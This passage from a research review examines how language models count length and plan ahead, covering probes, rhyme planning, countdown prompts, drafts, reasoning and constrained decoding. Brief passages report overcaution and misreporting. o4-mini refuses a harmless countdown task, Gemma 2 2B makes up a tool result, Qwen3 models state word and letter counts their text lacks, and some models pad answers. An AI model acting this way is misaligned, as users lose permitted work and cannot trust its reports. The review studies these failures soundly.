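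The researchers also disrupted the count by inserting the symbol "@@" into the aluminum text without changing the line length. Some of the counting heads then attended to the symbol as well as to the previous line break, and Haiku no longer predicted a new line. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tested had only a moderate effect. In listings of code changes, "@@" marks the start of a section, where a model may need to restart its count. Haiku's counter thus relies partly on cues that are usually reliable in its training data.

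Some of the mechanism remains unexplained, including how Haiku combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width and how it handles words of more than one token. The researchers derived a simple rule for the last step, deciding whether to break the line, from average activations. Given one place where the line should break and one where it should not, the rule ranked them correctly 91% of the time.

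### Approximate counts and exact lengths

Ten features represent the character count in Haiku, and each responds to a range of values. In the aluminum example, one active feature covers roughly 35 to 55 characters and another 45 to 65. The ranges get wider as the count grows, so the model represents large counts less precisely than small ones.

A count like this would suit approximate lengths better than exact ones. This is an inference, since Gurnee and colleagues did not ask Haiku to write to an exact length. Suppose a model had to write 82 characters and relied only on a count whose errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of about 5 characters. It would stop at exactly 82 about 8% of the time, but within 8 characters of the target about 91% of the time. Such errors affect line breaking less, because a count that is off by two matters only when the next word almost fills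 the line or barely exceeds it.

The calculation may underestimate how precisely the model can count, because the probes use an early layer and later layers could make the count more precise. It also leaves out the difficulty of ending the text naturally at the right place.

Other models also have length information in their activations. In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) had Llama, Phi-3 and Qwen2.5 models shorten sentences. They trained a small neural network as a probe to predict the number of tokens written so far from the second layer's attention output, with an R² of up to 0.99. For Llama 2 7B, the R² was 0.95 even when the prompt did not mention length. The model may therefore have this information whether or not the task requires it, perhaps as part of tracking token order.

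Moon and colleagues also changed the activations most closely related to length. When the prompt stated the desired length in detail, multiplying a few of these activations by negative numbers made the summaries longer, and multiplying them by positive numbers made them shorter. This shows that the activations affect length, but changing the average length of summaries is much easier than making the model stop at a given token.

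*How Much is Left?* (2026) found that a linear probe can read the approximate remaining length of a response from a model's activations. The study did not show that the model uses this estimate, so it does not call it a plan. In *LARFT* (2026), a study of training models to follow length instructions, probes could predict a response's final length from its first token, starting at about the tenth layer. If the prompt states a target length, such a probe may partly be reading the requested length rather than a plan for the response.

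### Correct counts inside, wrong answers outside

In 2026, two studies found that a model can give a wrong count while its activations contain the right one. Venkatesh asked five small models to count the word "apple" repeated ten times, separated by spaces. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B answered 8, and Llama 3.2 3B answered 14. Qwen2.5 3B and 7B answered correctly. In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe trained on lists of 3 to 15 apples predicted the correct count with an R² above 0.99 at every layer after the embedding.

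To find where the wrong answer came from, Venkatesh used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to its intermediate layers. This shows which number would be the most probable answer if the model stopped at a given layer. In layer 14 of 16 in Llama 3.2 1B, the most probable number was 12 before the feed-forward network, also called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and 8 after it. The change happened at a similar depth in the other two failing models, although it involved several layers in Llama 3.2 3B.

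Ablating the MLP block in layer 14 did not correct the answer. The model still answered 8 for lists of 9, 10 and 11 apples, and its answer for 12 and 15 apples changed from 8 to 16. In Llama 3.2 3B, Venkatesh replaced the output of the late MLP block with its average output for lists of different words. The model then gave the right answer for 8, 9 and 11 apples, but answered 11 for 10 apples and 13 for 12.

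The MLP blocks therefore contribute to the errors, but the results do not fully support Venkatesh's conclusion that they overwrite a correct count. In Llama 3.2 1B, the leading number was already 12 before the block for every tested length from 8 to 15. The probe may also have predicted the number of apples from the length of the prompt, since each apple was one token and the rest of the prompt stayed the same.

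The findings are specific to small models and a particular format. Llama 3.2 3B counted ten apples correctly when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated them. Llama 3.2 1B still answered 8 when commas separated the apples, but counted ten repetitions of the digit 1 correctly. Venkatesh analysed the internal steps on only one prompt per condition.

Ait Hou and colleagues tested seven larger models on lists of 3 to 15 words. The table shows results for five of them on lists of common words.

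| Model | Correct answers | Typical error | Probe correct when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 89% | Varied, slightly worse on odd counts | 86% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70% | A nearby even number for an odd count | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47% | Too low | 96% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 39% | A nearby even number for an odd count | 90% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | One of a few mid-sized numbers | 95% |

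Qwen 2.5 32B counted lists of ten common words correctly every time, but lists of eleven only 5% of the time, usually answering twelve. A gradual loss of precision would not produce such a sudden drop. Before instruction tuning, the model was already 47 percentage points more accurate on even counts than on odd ones, and tuning widened the gap to 77 points. A habit of giving certain numbers, learned in training, would explain these results better than an inability to count to eleven.

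As a check, the researchers shuffled the correct counts among the lists before training, and the probes were then right only about 7% of the time. As a second check, they trained probes to predict the model's own answer. When that answer was wrong, these probes predicted it correctly 40% to 76% of the time, less often than the original probes predicted the true count. However, a probe trained on lists of 3 to 10 words predicted about 10 for every longer list, so it had not detected a counter that works at any length.

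The errors almost disappeared when the prompt made the model list the items before giving the total. Ait Hou and colleagues tried this on Qwen 2.5 32B, Gemma 2 27B and OLMo 2 32B, and all three reached 97% to 100% accuracy on lists of 10 to 15 words. The models could therefore process these lists correctly, and their errors came from having to give the total without listing the items first.

Changing the models' activations was much less effective. Reversing and halving the output of one late MLP block corrected 20% of Qwen 2.5 32B's errors on odd counts but only 5.5% of Gemma 2 27B's, although the two models made the same kind of error. Across all lists, the change corrected 84 of Qwen's wrong answers but made 182 correct ones wrong. Models of the same family can also differ. The smaller Gemma 2 9B did not favour even numbers and tended to give one fixed number for longer lists.

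Neither study shows what happens when a model counts its own words. A fault in the last step of stating a number might not matter in that case, but the model could still end the text at the wrong point, even if a probe can read the correct count.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A rhyme is a position constraint, because the last word of a line must have a given sound. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses the rhyming word before it starts the line, then writes towards it. They had expected the model to write most of the line freely and look for a rhyme at the end.

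Researchers gave the language model Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. Haiku continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." In the attribution graph, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit.

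When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku reworded the whole line to end with "habit" instead. They also activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and Haiku ended the line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. This intervention also affected the words before the last one. After a first line about moonlight, for example, Haiku wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

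Haiku may not always plan this way. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, either their method missed the features or Haiku chose the rhyme later.

### How far other models plan

Hanna and Ameisen divide planning into two parts. In forward planning, the model represents a later word, and this representation causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the representation also changes the words in between so that they lead up to the planned word. They count a model as planning only if it does both.

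Researchers first tested planning over a very short distance. The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant", so the correct article depends on a noun the model has not yet written. Of five Qwen3 models, the two smallest always wrote "a", while the largest, with 14 billion parameters, wrote "an" more than 80% of the time. Features for "accountant" were already active before the article. Ablating them made "an" less probable, and amplifying them fivefold made it more probable where the model had failed. A model needs the same ability to avoid writing "an" when the next word will be "beach".

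The Qwen3 models planned much less in couplets. They wrote most of the second line with little preparation, then used the sound at the end of the first line when the second was nearly finished. Steering the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models produce a different rhyme about 40% of the time. But the new wording led to the new rhyme no better than the original wording did, so Hanna and Ameisen found forward planning but no clear backward planning.

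Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model towards a new rhyme by adding the average difference between its activations for lines with the new sound and lines with the old one. This changed the rhyme in all the models, though less reliably in those that rhymed worst. To test for backward planning, they removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. For example, given "And stood for years, enduring every", a model might produce "trick" again. All the models reproduced the intended rhyme sound more often than chance, which suggests that the rhyme had influenced the earlier words in the line.

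The two studies disagree partly because they used different interventions and measures of planning. In most models, Maar and colleagues could steer the rhyme reliably only at the last word of the first line. Steering there may only change the sound the model has to match, which the model can still look up at the end of the second line, so the result does not show when the model chose its rhyme. The test with the missing word is better evidence that the model's computation in the middle of the line prepares for the end.

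Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, examined whether models use the rhyme information that probes can read at the line break. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models they tested, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from activations there. They then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in up to 63% of lines in Gemma 3 27B, but almost never appeared in Qwen3 32B or Llama 3.1 70B. Those two models still relied on the last word of the first line, although the line break also contained the information. The Gemma figure is rough because it comes from five pairs of poems and ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs.

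In ordinary prose, Ma and Rui's probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than word frequency alone did, so they gave no evidence that the models generally prepare particular words that far ahead. The models may do so only when something like a rhyme makes one word important.

The smallest models show even less planning at the line break. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Activating a rhyme word's features at the line break usually made the model write that word at the start of the line and left the rhyme unchanged. Replacing all the activations at the line break with those from a poem with another rhyme changed the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin regards these results as limiting where the finding about Haiku applies, not as refuting it.

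A model can therefore plan ahead even though it writes one token at a time. In Haiku and Gemma 3 27B, activations at the line break influence a rhyme several words later. The evidence is also consistent with models often failing to plan. Planning varies between models of similar size, and even a model that can plan may not do so in every text. None of these studies examined the strongest models of 2026, which may plan further ahead.

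### Planning an ending and a length together

*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) uses prompts that require an exact number of words, such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'." These prompts are closer to the constraints in COLLIE than rhyming is. For targets below 11 words, almost all of the model's sentences had exactly the right length. Errors grew slowly for longer targets, and the median error was still less than four words at a target of 24 words.

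The researchers used patching to trace the length information to attention heads they call "countdown" heads. According to the study, the model uses the same small group of components to count down in other tasks. It therefore has a mechanism that relates the requested length to the text it is writing, in addition to any general estimate of the text's length.

The near-perfect results below 11 words contrast with the 49.5% compliance that Zhan and colleagues found for answers of 5 to 12 words, but the models and tasks differ. A sentence that only has to end in "telescope" can be about almost anything, while an answer about photosynthesis has to include particular facts. The larger errors at 24 words could mean that the model's count becomes less precise as it grows, but a longer sentence also gives the model more chances to choose a phrase that cannot end at the required word count.

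## Experiments that add a visible counter, a draft or feedback

A probe can find a count inside a model without showing that the model can use it to stop at the right length. Researchers can test the cause of a failure more directly by giving the model something it may lack, such as a running word count, and checking whether it still fails. If it succeeds, the lack of that aid was probably part of the cause. This is not certain, because most aids change several things at once. For example, a prompt that makes a model number its words also reminds it of the target at every step.

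### How well models estimate their own length

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, had three small open models summarize US government reports in 100 to 400 tokens. Each model then read its own summaries and estimated how many tokens they contained. Both the estimates and the models' control of length got worse as the summaries got longer. The Qwen3 models that estimated more accurately also tended to come closer to their targets. Llama 3.1 8B estimated word counts much better than token counts, and followed word targets better than token targets.

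This link between estimating and controlling length is weaker evidence than it looks. Xiao and colleagues measured errors in tokens. An estimate that is always 10% off would be off by 10 tokens at a length of 100 and by 40 at a length of 400, so both kinds of error could grow with length without one causing the other. The comparison between models also includes only three.

*LARFT* trained four small models only to count the words in a text, then measured how well they followed length instructions. On LIFEBench, the length score of Llama 3.2 3B went from 40.9 to 40.7, and that of Qwen2.5 3B from 46.0 to 46.8. The counting training helped only after further training that rewarded the right length. Models given both kinds of training then scored 3.9 points higher on average than models given only the second. Learning to count the words in a finished text may not give a model a count it can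 use while writing.

### Feedback at the end of each sentence

Xiao and colleagues then gave the model a running count as it wrote. Their software pauses the model at the end of each sentence, counts the tokens so far, and inserts a marker such as `<used_tokens=87>` into the text before the model continues. The prompt explains what the marker means. The same method works for counting words or sentences.

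The table shows results for summaries and short biographies, with targets of 100 to 400 words or 5 to 30 sentences. Each cell gives two results, the first with a plain instruction and the second with feedback.

| Task and model | Average error in words | Within 10 words of the target | Exact number of sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Qwen3-4B | 70.7 → 32.0 | 8.3% → 38.5% | 16.4% → 47.8% |
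| Summaries, Qwen3-8B | 60.6 → 21.2 | 6.1% → 47.5% | 35.6% → 79.5% |
| Summaries, Llama 3.1 8B | 32.8 → 16.2 | 14.3% → 43.2% | 46.6% → 80.1% |
| Biographies, Qwen3-4B | 27.7 → 19.4 | 29.8% → 52.0% | 20.6% → 81.7% |
| Biographies, Qwen3-8B | 55.1 → 9.2 | 8.6% → 73.7% | 26.4% → 97.9% |
| Biographies, Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7 → 22.0 | 10.2% → 45.2% | 24.5% → 80.2% |

The models hit sentence targets far more reliably than word targets, even though a word count could be off by 10 and still pass. A model can write exactly 20 sentences by stopping when the counter reaches 20, but to write 200 words it also has to fit its last sentence into the remaining words, and the counter does not help with that until the sentence ends. Stopping in time could still account for much of the improvement. If every sentence had 25 words and a model always stopped at the last sentence end it could reach without going over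 the target, it would finish within 10 words of the target 44% of the time.

Feedback sometimes made large errors worse. With token targets, Qwen3-4B came within 10 tokens of the target more often in both tasks, but its average error rose from 58 to 61 tokens in summaries and from 80 to 93 in biographies. Quality ratings changed little for summaries and biographies, but for general questions Qwen3-8B's rating fell from 8.06 to 7.50 out of 10 with word targets and from 7.83 to 6.78 with token targets. Xiao and colleagues observed that the model sometimes padded its answers to reach the required length. Adding one worked example to the prompt brought the rating with token targets back to 7.83 and cut the average error from 61 tokens to 10.

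### Separating counting from other errors

Yuan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation*, tried to measure how much each step of the task contributes to errors in length. They distinguished four abilities:

- **Identifying** is recognizing what counts as one word. The models wrote a running number after each word of a given text. The researchers subtracted the error that remained when every word was just the letter "A".
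- **Counting** is keeping the total. The models gave the running number only once every few words, which requires them to count the words in between.
- **Planning** is dividing the total among the parts of a text, such as 150 words for an introduction.
- **Aligning** is ending the text when the model's own count reaches the target.

Counting contributed most to the overall error, followed by identifying, aligning and planning. In this study, a plan only had to contain section lengths that added up to the target, so the small planning error does not show that models are good at preparing an ending. A model that ran out of words mid-phrase would make an aligning error, although it might have avoided the problem by choosing its earlier words differently.

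Yuan and colleagues also found that inserting numbers more often made the count more accurate but caused models to end their texts too early. Their method, MarkerGen, therefore inserts markers with exact counts rarely at first and more often near the end. For a 200-word text, the markers come after 100, 150 and 175 words, and so on. The model first makes a plan, then writes a draft with little attention to length, and finally rewrites the draft with the markers.

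With Llama 3.1 70B, this reduced the average length error from 11.1% to 3.2% for news summaries and from 10.4% to 2.6% for stories. The comparison method also planned first and kept the best of several attempts, so planning and repeated attempts alone do not explain the improvement. The draft, the rewriting and the counter could all have contributed.

Xiao and colleagues found that their own implementation of MarkerGen made the text worse. The quality rating of Llama 3.1 8B's summaries with word targets fell from 4.81 to 3.54 out of 5, while the rating with feedback at sentence ends was 4.72. They suggest that markers in the middle of a sentence disrupt its flow.

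### Countdown prompting

Xie and Lee had the model write the counter itself. Their prompt, called CAPEL, requires a number before every word, counting down from the target. A five-word answer about photosynthesis would look like this:

`<5>Plants <4>make <3>food <2>from <1>light. <0>`

The model must stop after `<0>`, and software removes the markers before the checker counts the words. Each step requires only the previous number, as with a numbered list.

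Xie and Lee chose one marker per word because models had trouble counting even short sentences. When they asked 11 models for the length of a given English sentence, average accuracy was at least 95% for sentences of one or two words but below 20% for ten-word sentences. However, they asked for the number of "tokens" and scored the answers by the number of words, so some correct token counts may have been marked wrong.

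The table shows results for English text on any topic, with targets from 1 to 1,000 words. Deviation is the average distance from the target, as a percentage of the target.

| Model | Exact length, plain instruction | Exact length, countdown | Average deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.9% | 94.2% | 24% → 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.7% | 86.8% | 147% → 1% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 0.6% | 83.1% | 49% → 7% |
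| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 5.6% | 80.9% | 68% → 64% |
| GPT-4o | 1.3% | 78.0% | 59% → 11% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.3% | 75.9% | 28% → 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6% | 72.1% | 162% → 7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.6% | 38.9% | 84% → 5% |
| o4-mini | 41.6% | 51.2% | 4% → 48% |

This is strong evidence that most of these models missed exact lengths largely because they lacked a reliable count. GPT-4.1 still read tokens, wrote from left to right and could not revise its text, yet it failed only about one time in 17. The free choice of topic made the task easier, since a model with three words left can add almost any three words that fit. Besides supplying a count, the prompt also defines a word, gives a correct example, lists typical mistakes and shows clearly where to stop.

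In the two rows for Qwen3-32B, reasoning alone raised the exact rate by 5 points, while the countdown alone raised it by more than 82. Adding reasoning to the countdown brought no further gain.

The paper's figures for GPT-4.1 nano are doubtful. Its exact rate is 46.0% both with and without the countdown, and the other two measures are also identical. With a plain instruction, the same model reached only 0.5% to 3.8% on Chinese text and two other benchmarks, so one column probably repeats the other by mistake. The model's apparent lead over GPT-4.1 with a plain instruction is poor evidence that a very small model can hit exact lengths without a countdown.

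Results were more mixed for Chinese, where the target was a number of characters. With the countdown, GPT-4.1 rose from 1.8% to 53.7% and Qwen3-8B from 0.5% to 78.0%, but DeepSeek-V3 rose only from 0.5% to 1.0%. Chinese tokens often contain more than one character, so a model may write two characters after a single marker. This could explain DeepSeek-V3's result, but Qwen3-8B's score shows that the problem is avoidable.

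### The cost in quality

Xie and Lee also tested the countdown on 175 questions and writing tasks that each required an exact length. The share of GPT-4.1's answers that met the requirement exactly rose from 9.7% to 74.9%, according to the paper's tables, although its abstract and text give figures above 95%. GPT-4.1's average quality rating, assigned by o4-mini, fell from 4.84 to 4.06.

| Method, with GPT-4.1 | Exact length | Quality rating | Average number of rewrites |
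|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 9.7% | 4.84 | 0 |
| Countdown | 74.9% | 4.06 | 0 |
| Draft, then countdown | 66.9% | 5.33 | 0 |
| Repeated rewriting, earlier attempts in view | 67.4% | 5.78 | 8.2 |

In the draft-first version, the model writes a free draft and then rewrites it with the countdown in the same response. This gave better answers than the plain instruction and kept most of the gain in compliance. The countdown therefore seems to lower quality partly because the model has to decide what to say while counting words. Repeated rewriting gave the highest quality and about the same exact rate as the draft-first version, but required about eight more calls to the model.

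GPT-4o's quality rating hardly changed, and the ratings of all three Qwen3 models rose. A model can hit the exact length more often but make larger errors when it misses. Qwen3-8B's exact rate on these questions rose from 2.3% to 40.6%, while its average error grew from 23 words to 464.

The countdown made o4-mini less accurate in some tests. In Chinese, its exact rate fell from 72.3% to 18.0%. The model sometimes refused or stopped after the first few markers. Xie and Lee attribute this to safety training, since a countdown may resemble a request to reveal hidden reasoning. GPT-4o mini sometimes ignored the markers and wrote normal text. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B scored 10.1% in Chinese when given a plain instruction and zero with the countdown.

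Long targets remained difficult as well. On LIFEBench, whose targets go up to 8,192, the countdown raised the share of GPT-4.1's outputs with exactly the requested length from 4.5% to 39.1%. Four of the seven models stayed above 60% exact up to a target of 256, then declined. Most outputs that missed the target were one word or character short, because the model had merged a marker with the word after it.

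### Numbering a draft

In *Plan-and-Write*, Akinfaderin, Subramanian and Sehwag (2025) prompted models to write a draft as a numbered list with one word per line, so that the numbering served as a counter, and then copy the same words into a normal paragraph. Only the paragraph counts as the output. They tested six models on summaries of Amazon's 2023 letter to shareholders, with eight target lengths from 20 to 5,000 words.

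Numbering, or a similar prompt with an outline and a word count, improved accuracy for four of the six models, mainly at short and medium lengths. With numbering, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average deviation was 8.8%, which is 37.6% lower than with the better of two plain instructions. All the summaries were of the same document, so the results may not apply to other kinds of writing.

The paper's 20-word example also shows that an output can meet a word count without being a complete sentence. The plain prompt produced two complete sentences with 26 words. The numbered version begins "Amazon's strong financial results, customer experience, and focus on building primitive services" and ends without a main verb. It has 20 words by the paper's count and 19 if a program splits it at spaces.

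### Switching reasoning on and off

Reasoning models did far better than others on COLLIE, but pairs of related models differed little on LIFEBench. Several studies have since compared the same model with and without reasoning, and some found that reasoning lowered compliance.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, told models to reason step by step before answering prompts from IFEval. All but one of the models then followed fewer instructions. Llama 3 8B's score fell from 75.2% to 59.0%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 90.6% to 90.2%, both when prompted to reason and when using its built-in thinking mode.

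Li and colleagues read the answers to all 541 prompts to see what reasoning had changed. Reasoning helped with unusual exact requirements, such as using the letter "q" six times or writing exactly 15 capitalized words. It hurt when the model focused on content and overran a word limit, or added a helpful comment that broke a rule. They also measured attention to the words in the prompt that state the constraints, and found that it was lower during the answer when the model had reasoned first. This may explain some of the failures, but attention alone does not show what caused them.

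Models sometimes did better when they also checked and revised their answers. Qwen2.5 7B followed 63.6% of instructions when answering directly, 57.7% after reasoning, and 74.3% when it also reviewed its reasoning and answer. For Llama 3.2 1B, reviewing lowered the rate further, from 40.7% to 34.9%. A very small model may change correct answers because it cannot check them reliably.

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, tested five Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, the share of IFEval prompts on which a model followed every instruction fell by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points. A larger share of prompts, 10% to 20%, changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass, but these changes partly cancelled out.

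Reasoning raised the average pass rate by 5.3 points for a group of instructions that includes word limits and letter counts. It lowered the rate by 8.5 points for another group, which includes avoiding commas, writing only in lowercase and ending with an exact phrase. Senthil Kumar sorted the instructions into these groups after seeing the results, so a difference between them was expected. Applying the same groups to other models is a better test. In four Hunyuan models from Tencent, reasoning raised the first group's rate by 11 to 20 points and lowered the second's by 5 to 10.

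The result for exact final phrases is surprising because a model that drafts first has its ending available before it writes the answer. However, models may miss a final phrase because they add something after it, as Li and colleagues observed, rather than because they fail to prepare for it. Longer answers also give a model more chances to include a comma or a capital letter. When Senthil Kumar compared only answers of similar length, the loss in the second group shrank from 8.5 points to about 2.

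Other studies also found that reasoning had mixed effects. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) found that many reasoning models followed instructions better with more reasoning, but that Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse than their non-reasoning counterparts. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) added constraints to mathematics problems and found that models followed them less well as their reasoning got longer. Larni and colleagues found that reasoning made no real difference on spelling tasks that Gemma 4 31B could already do almost perfectly.

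### Plans that never become drafts

Two of Senthil Kumar's examples show that a model can reason about a constraint and still break it. Qwen3-1.7B was asked to write two poems with at least 300 words in total. In its reasoning, it chose images, considered a rhyme scheme and set a goal of 150 words per poem, but it wrote no draft. Its answer ends with "(Word count: 300)" but has 247 words.

Qwen3-4B had to write an employee assessment rubric that used the letter "i" fewer than six times. It went through possible headings and criteria, making mistakes such as finding an "i" in "to". It settled on five headings, assigned one "i" to each and concluded that the total was five. It then wrote a full page of text that it had not drafted. In its answer, the model reported five i's, but the text contains 69.

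In both cases, the reasoning contained only a goal or a partial outline, so the model wrote most of the answer without drafting it first. How much reasoning helps with an exact constraint therefore depends on what the model writes in it. A model that has written a complete draft with numbered words can copy it, but one that has only planned two 150-word poems still has to count as it writes them.

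### Why drafts suit short targets

A complete numbered draft takes little extra output for a sentence but a lot for a long text. On LIFEBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 466 words of reasoning for a 16-word story. At that rate, a 1,024-word story would need about 30,000 words of reasoning, five times as many as Claude actually wrote.

Small errors also add up. If a model numbers and copies each word correctly 99.9% of the time, and any slip ruins the count, it would finish a 10-word draft without a slip 99% of the time, but a 1,000-word draft only 37% of the time. Revision is also harder for longer drafts. If a 10-word sentence is one word too long, the model can drop an adjective and number the sentence again. Dropping an adjective would also correct a 1,001-word story that should have 1,000 words, but the model would first have to establish that the total was exactly 1,001, then copy the other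 1,000 words unchanged.

*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) found a similar limit when models counted up to 20 items scattered through passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. Most of the models could be run with or without reasoning. Without reasoning, accuracy fell sharply for larger counts even in short passages. With reasoning, the models looked for one item at a time and stayed accurate over a wider range, but their accuracy dropped when a large count came with a long passage. Each step depends on finding the next item. A model that checks its own long draft has to do much the same thing.

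In one model that Dai and Fan examined, turning on reasoning lowered the number of items the model could count by 40%, because it kept recounting the items in groups until it reached its output limit.

### Counting with a code tool

Many AI products let a model run short programs. To write exactly 100 words, the model can save a draft, count its words with a program and revise the draft until the count is right. Counting is the most error-prone part of checking a draft, and a program counts accurately even in a long text.

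The model still has to make the correction, and in the COLLIE study GPT-4 often failed to do so even with automated feedback. Stronger models may revise better, but even with a correct count they have to work out which words to cut. The program must also count words the same way the checker does, and the model has to run it. Gemma 2 2B made up the result instead.

A code tool gives the model a count, but it also prompts the model to try again, and more attempts raise the chance of success even without a count. A higher score with the tool would therefore not by itself show that the model failed earlier because it could not count. A fair comparison would allow the same number of rewrites with and without the count.

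### Developers' advice on word limits

In 2024, Anthropic's *Reducing latency*, a guide for software developers, said that asking for an exact word count or a word limit works less well than asking for a limit on sentences or paragraphs, because language models count tokens instead of words.

The advice is consistent with the results of Xiao and colleagues. In five of six comparisons without feedback, their models hit an exact number of sentences more often than they came within 10 words of a target. The explanation fits the evidence less well, because models that counted tokens should find token targets easier than word targets. In summaries, Llama 3.1 8B missed token targets by 109 tokens on average but word targets by only 33 words. Yuan and colleagues likewise found that models identified words more accurately than tokens. A simpler explanation is that a text has far fewer sentences than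 words, and a sentence limit lets the model finish its last sentence at any length.

By November 2026, Anthropic had removed the warning from the guide. The guide now recommends asking for shorter answers and setting a maximum number of output tokens, and it gives a sample prompt for a summary "in 2 sentences". The removal does not show that newer models can hit exact word counts. A token limit cannot replace a word limit, because it can cut the text off mid-sentence and developers have to leave room in it for the model's reasoning.

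### What each aid supplies

The aids differ in how much of the task they leave to the model.

| Aid | What the model receives | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Count after each sentence | The exact length so far | Fit the last sentence into the remaining words |
| Countdown before each word | The exact number of words left | Lead the sentence to an ending in time |
| Free draft | The content and a possible ending | Count the words and adjust the text |
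| Numbered draft | The content, an ending and a count | Revise if necessary, then copy without changes |
| Program's count of a draft | The size of the error | Find a revision that removes it |

If a visible counter improves the results, this suggests that the model had trouble counting, especially if it could not revise. An improvement with a draft is harder to interpret, because a draft shows the model how the text ends, lets it make corrections and often includes a count. In the ten-word sentence about the beach, a countdown would show that "beach" is due at marker 4, but the model could still write "an" at marker 5. With a draft, the model could see the clash between "an" and "beach" while it could still fix it.

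The effect of a draft is easier to isolate when the model already has a counter. Xie and Lee's experiment with GPT-4.1 comes closest to this test. Adding a draft raised the quality rating from 4.06 to 5.33, but the share of answers with exactly the requested length fell from 74.9% to 66.9%. The questions did not require particular words at particular places, a task in which seeing the ending in advance should matter more.

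## Experiments that change the decoder, the training or the order of writing

Counters, drafts and feedback change the text a model reads as it writes. Researchers can also change the decoder (the software that picks each token from the model's probabilities), the model's training, or the order in which it writes. A decoder that enforces a constraint can make every output comply, so text quality then matters more than the compliance rate.

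### Masking a sentence of fixed length

The simplest change to the decoder is masking, which blocks every token that would break the constraint. Suppose a sentence must have exactly 30 characters, counting spaces and the full stop. The software counts the characters so far, blocks any token that is too long for the remaining space, and reserves the last character for the full stop.

| Text so far | Characters left | Next step |
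|---|---|---|
| The museum opened a new | 7 | The model prefers " wing", which fits |
| The museum opened a new wing | 2 | The model prefers to stop, but the sentence would have only 29 characters |
| The museum opened a new wings | 1 | The software adds the full stop |

"The museum opened a new wings." has 30 characters and passes, but it is ungrammatical. The model should have written "annex" instead of "wing". Both words fitted when the model chose between them, so the mask did not favor "annex". To choose well, the decoder would need each word's continuation probability, the chance that the word leads to a valid text.

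### Estimating the continuation with a smaller model

No efficient method computes continuation probabilities exactly for every language model, so Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, estimated them with a simpler model. Their method, GeLaTo, makes a left-to-right model include required keywords. It works as follows:

1. The language model writes a large number of texts without any keywords to include. The researchers used GPT-2 large, an OpenAI model from 2019, and drew 200,000 texts of 32 tokens for each of 40 rounds of training.
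2. A hidden Markov model (HMM) learns to imitate these texts. It assumes that each token depends only on a hidden state, and each hidden state only on the state before it. This HMM had 4,096 possible states.
3. For a given set of keywords, the software fills in a table, working backwards from the end of the text. The table gives the probability that the rest of the text will contain the missing keywords, for every hidden state, number of remaining tokens and set of missing keywords. It also covers partly written keywords, since "frisbee" takes three tokens in GPT-2.
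4. At each step, the software multiplies GPT-2's probability for every possible next token by the HMM's estimate of the continuation probability, then rescales the results.

Suppose GPT-2 has written "A dog" and the sentence still needs the word "frisbee". GPT-2 gives "sleeps" a probability of 0.30 and "catches" a probability of 0.10. The HMM estimates that "frisbee" will appear later 1% of the time after "sleeps" and 20% of the time after "catches". Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.003 for "sleeps" and 0.02 for "catches", so "catches" is now almost seven times as likely.

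When little room is left, the HMM's estimate is zero for any token after which "frisbee" would no longer fit. Every finished text therefore contains the keywords, even if the HMM imitates GPT-2 poorly. The HMM's other estimates affect only how naturally the text leads up to the keywords.

On CommonGen, GeLaTo included all the required words in 100% of sentences. When both methods used a GPT-2 fine-tuned on the task, A*esque, an earlier method that searches for good continuations, did so in 97.9%. GeLaTo also scored higher (34.1 against 28.2) on BLEU-4, which measures how many word sequences a text shares with human-written answers. Human raters found its sentences as plausible as those of the fine-tuned GPT-2 alone (2.52 for both) and gave them a higher overall rating (2.60 against 2.28).

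The researchers also generated text with versions of the HMM from different stages of training. BLEU scores rose as the HMM got better at predicting GPT-2's texts. The language model and the keywords stayed the same, so this is good evidence that better estimates of the continuation improve the text itself.

GeLaTo is slower than ordinary generation. For five keywords, it took 41.6 seconds per sentence when it kept 16 candidate texts at a time and 127.6 seconds when it kept 128. GPT-2 alone took 29.3 and 33.7 seconds. Each additional keyword also doubles the number of sets in the table, which grows from 32 for five keywords to about a million for 20, so the method is unsuitable for the lists of hundreds of keywords that recent models can handle from a prompt.

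### A better summary of the text so far

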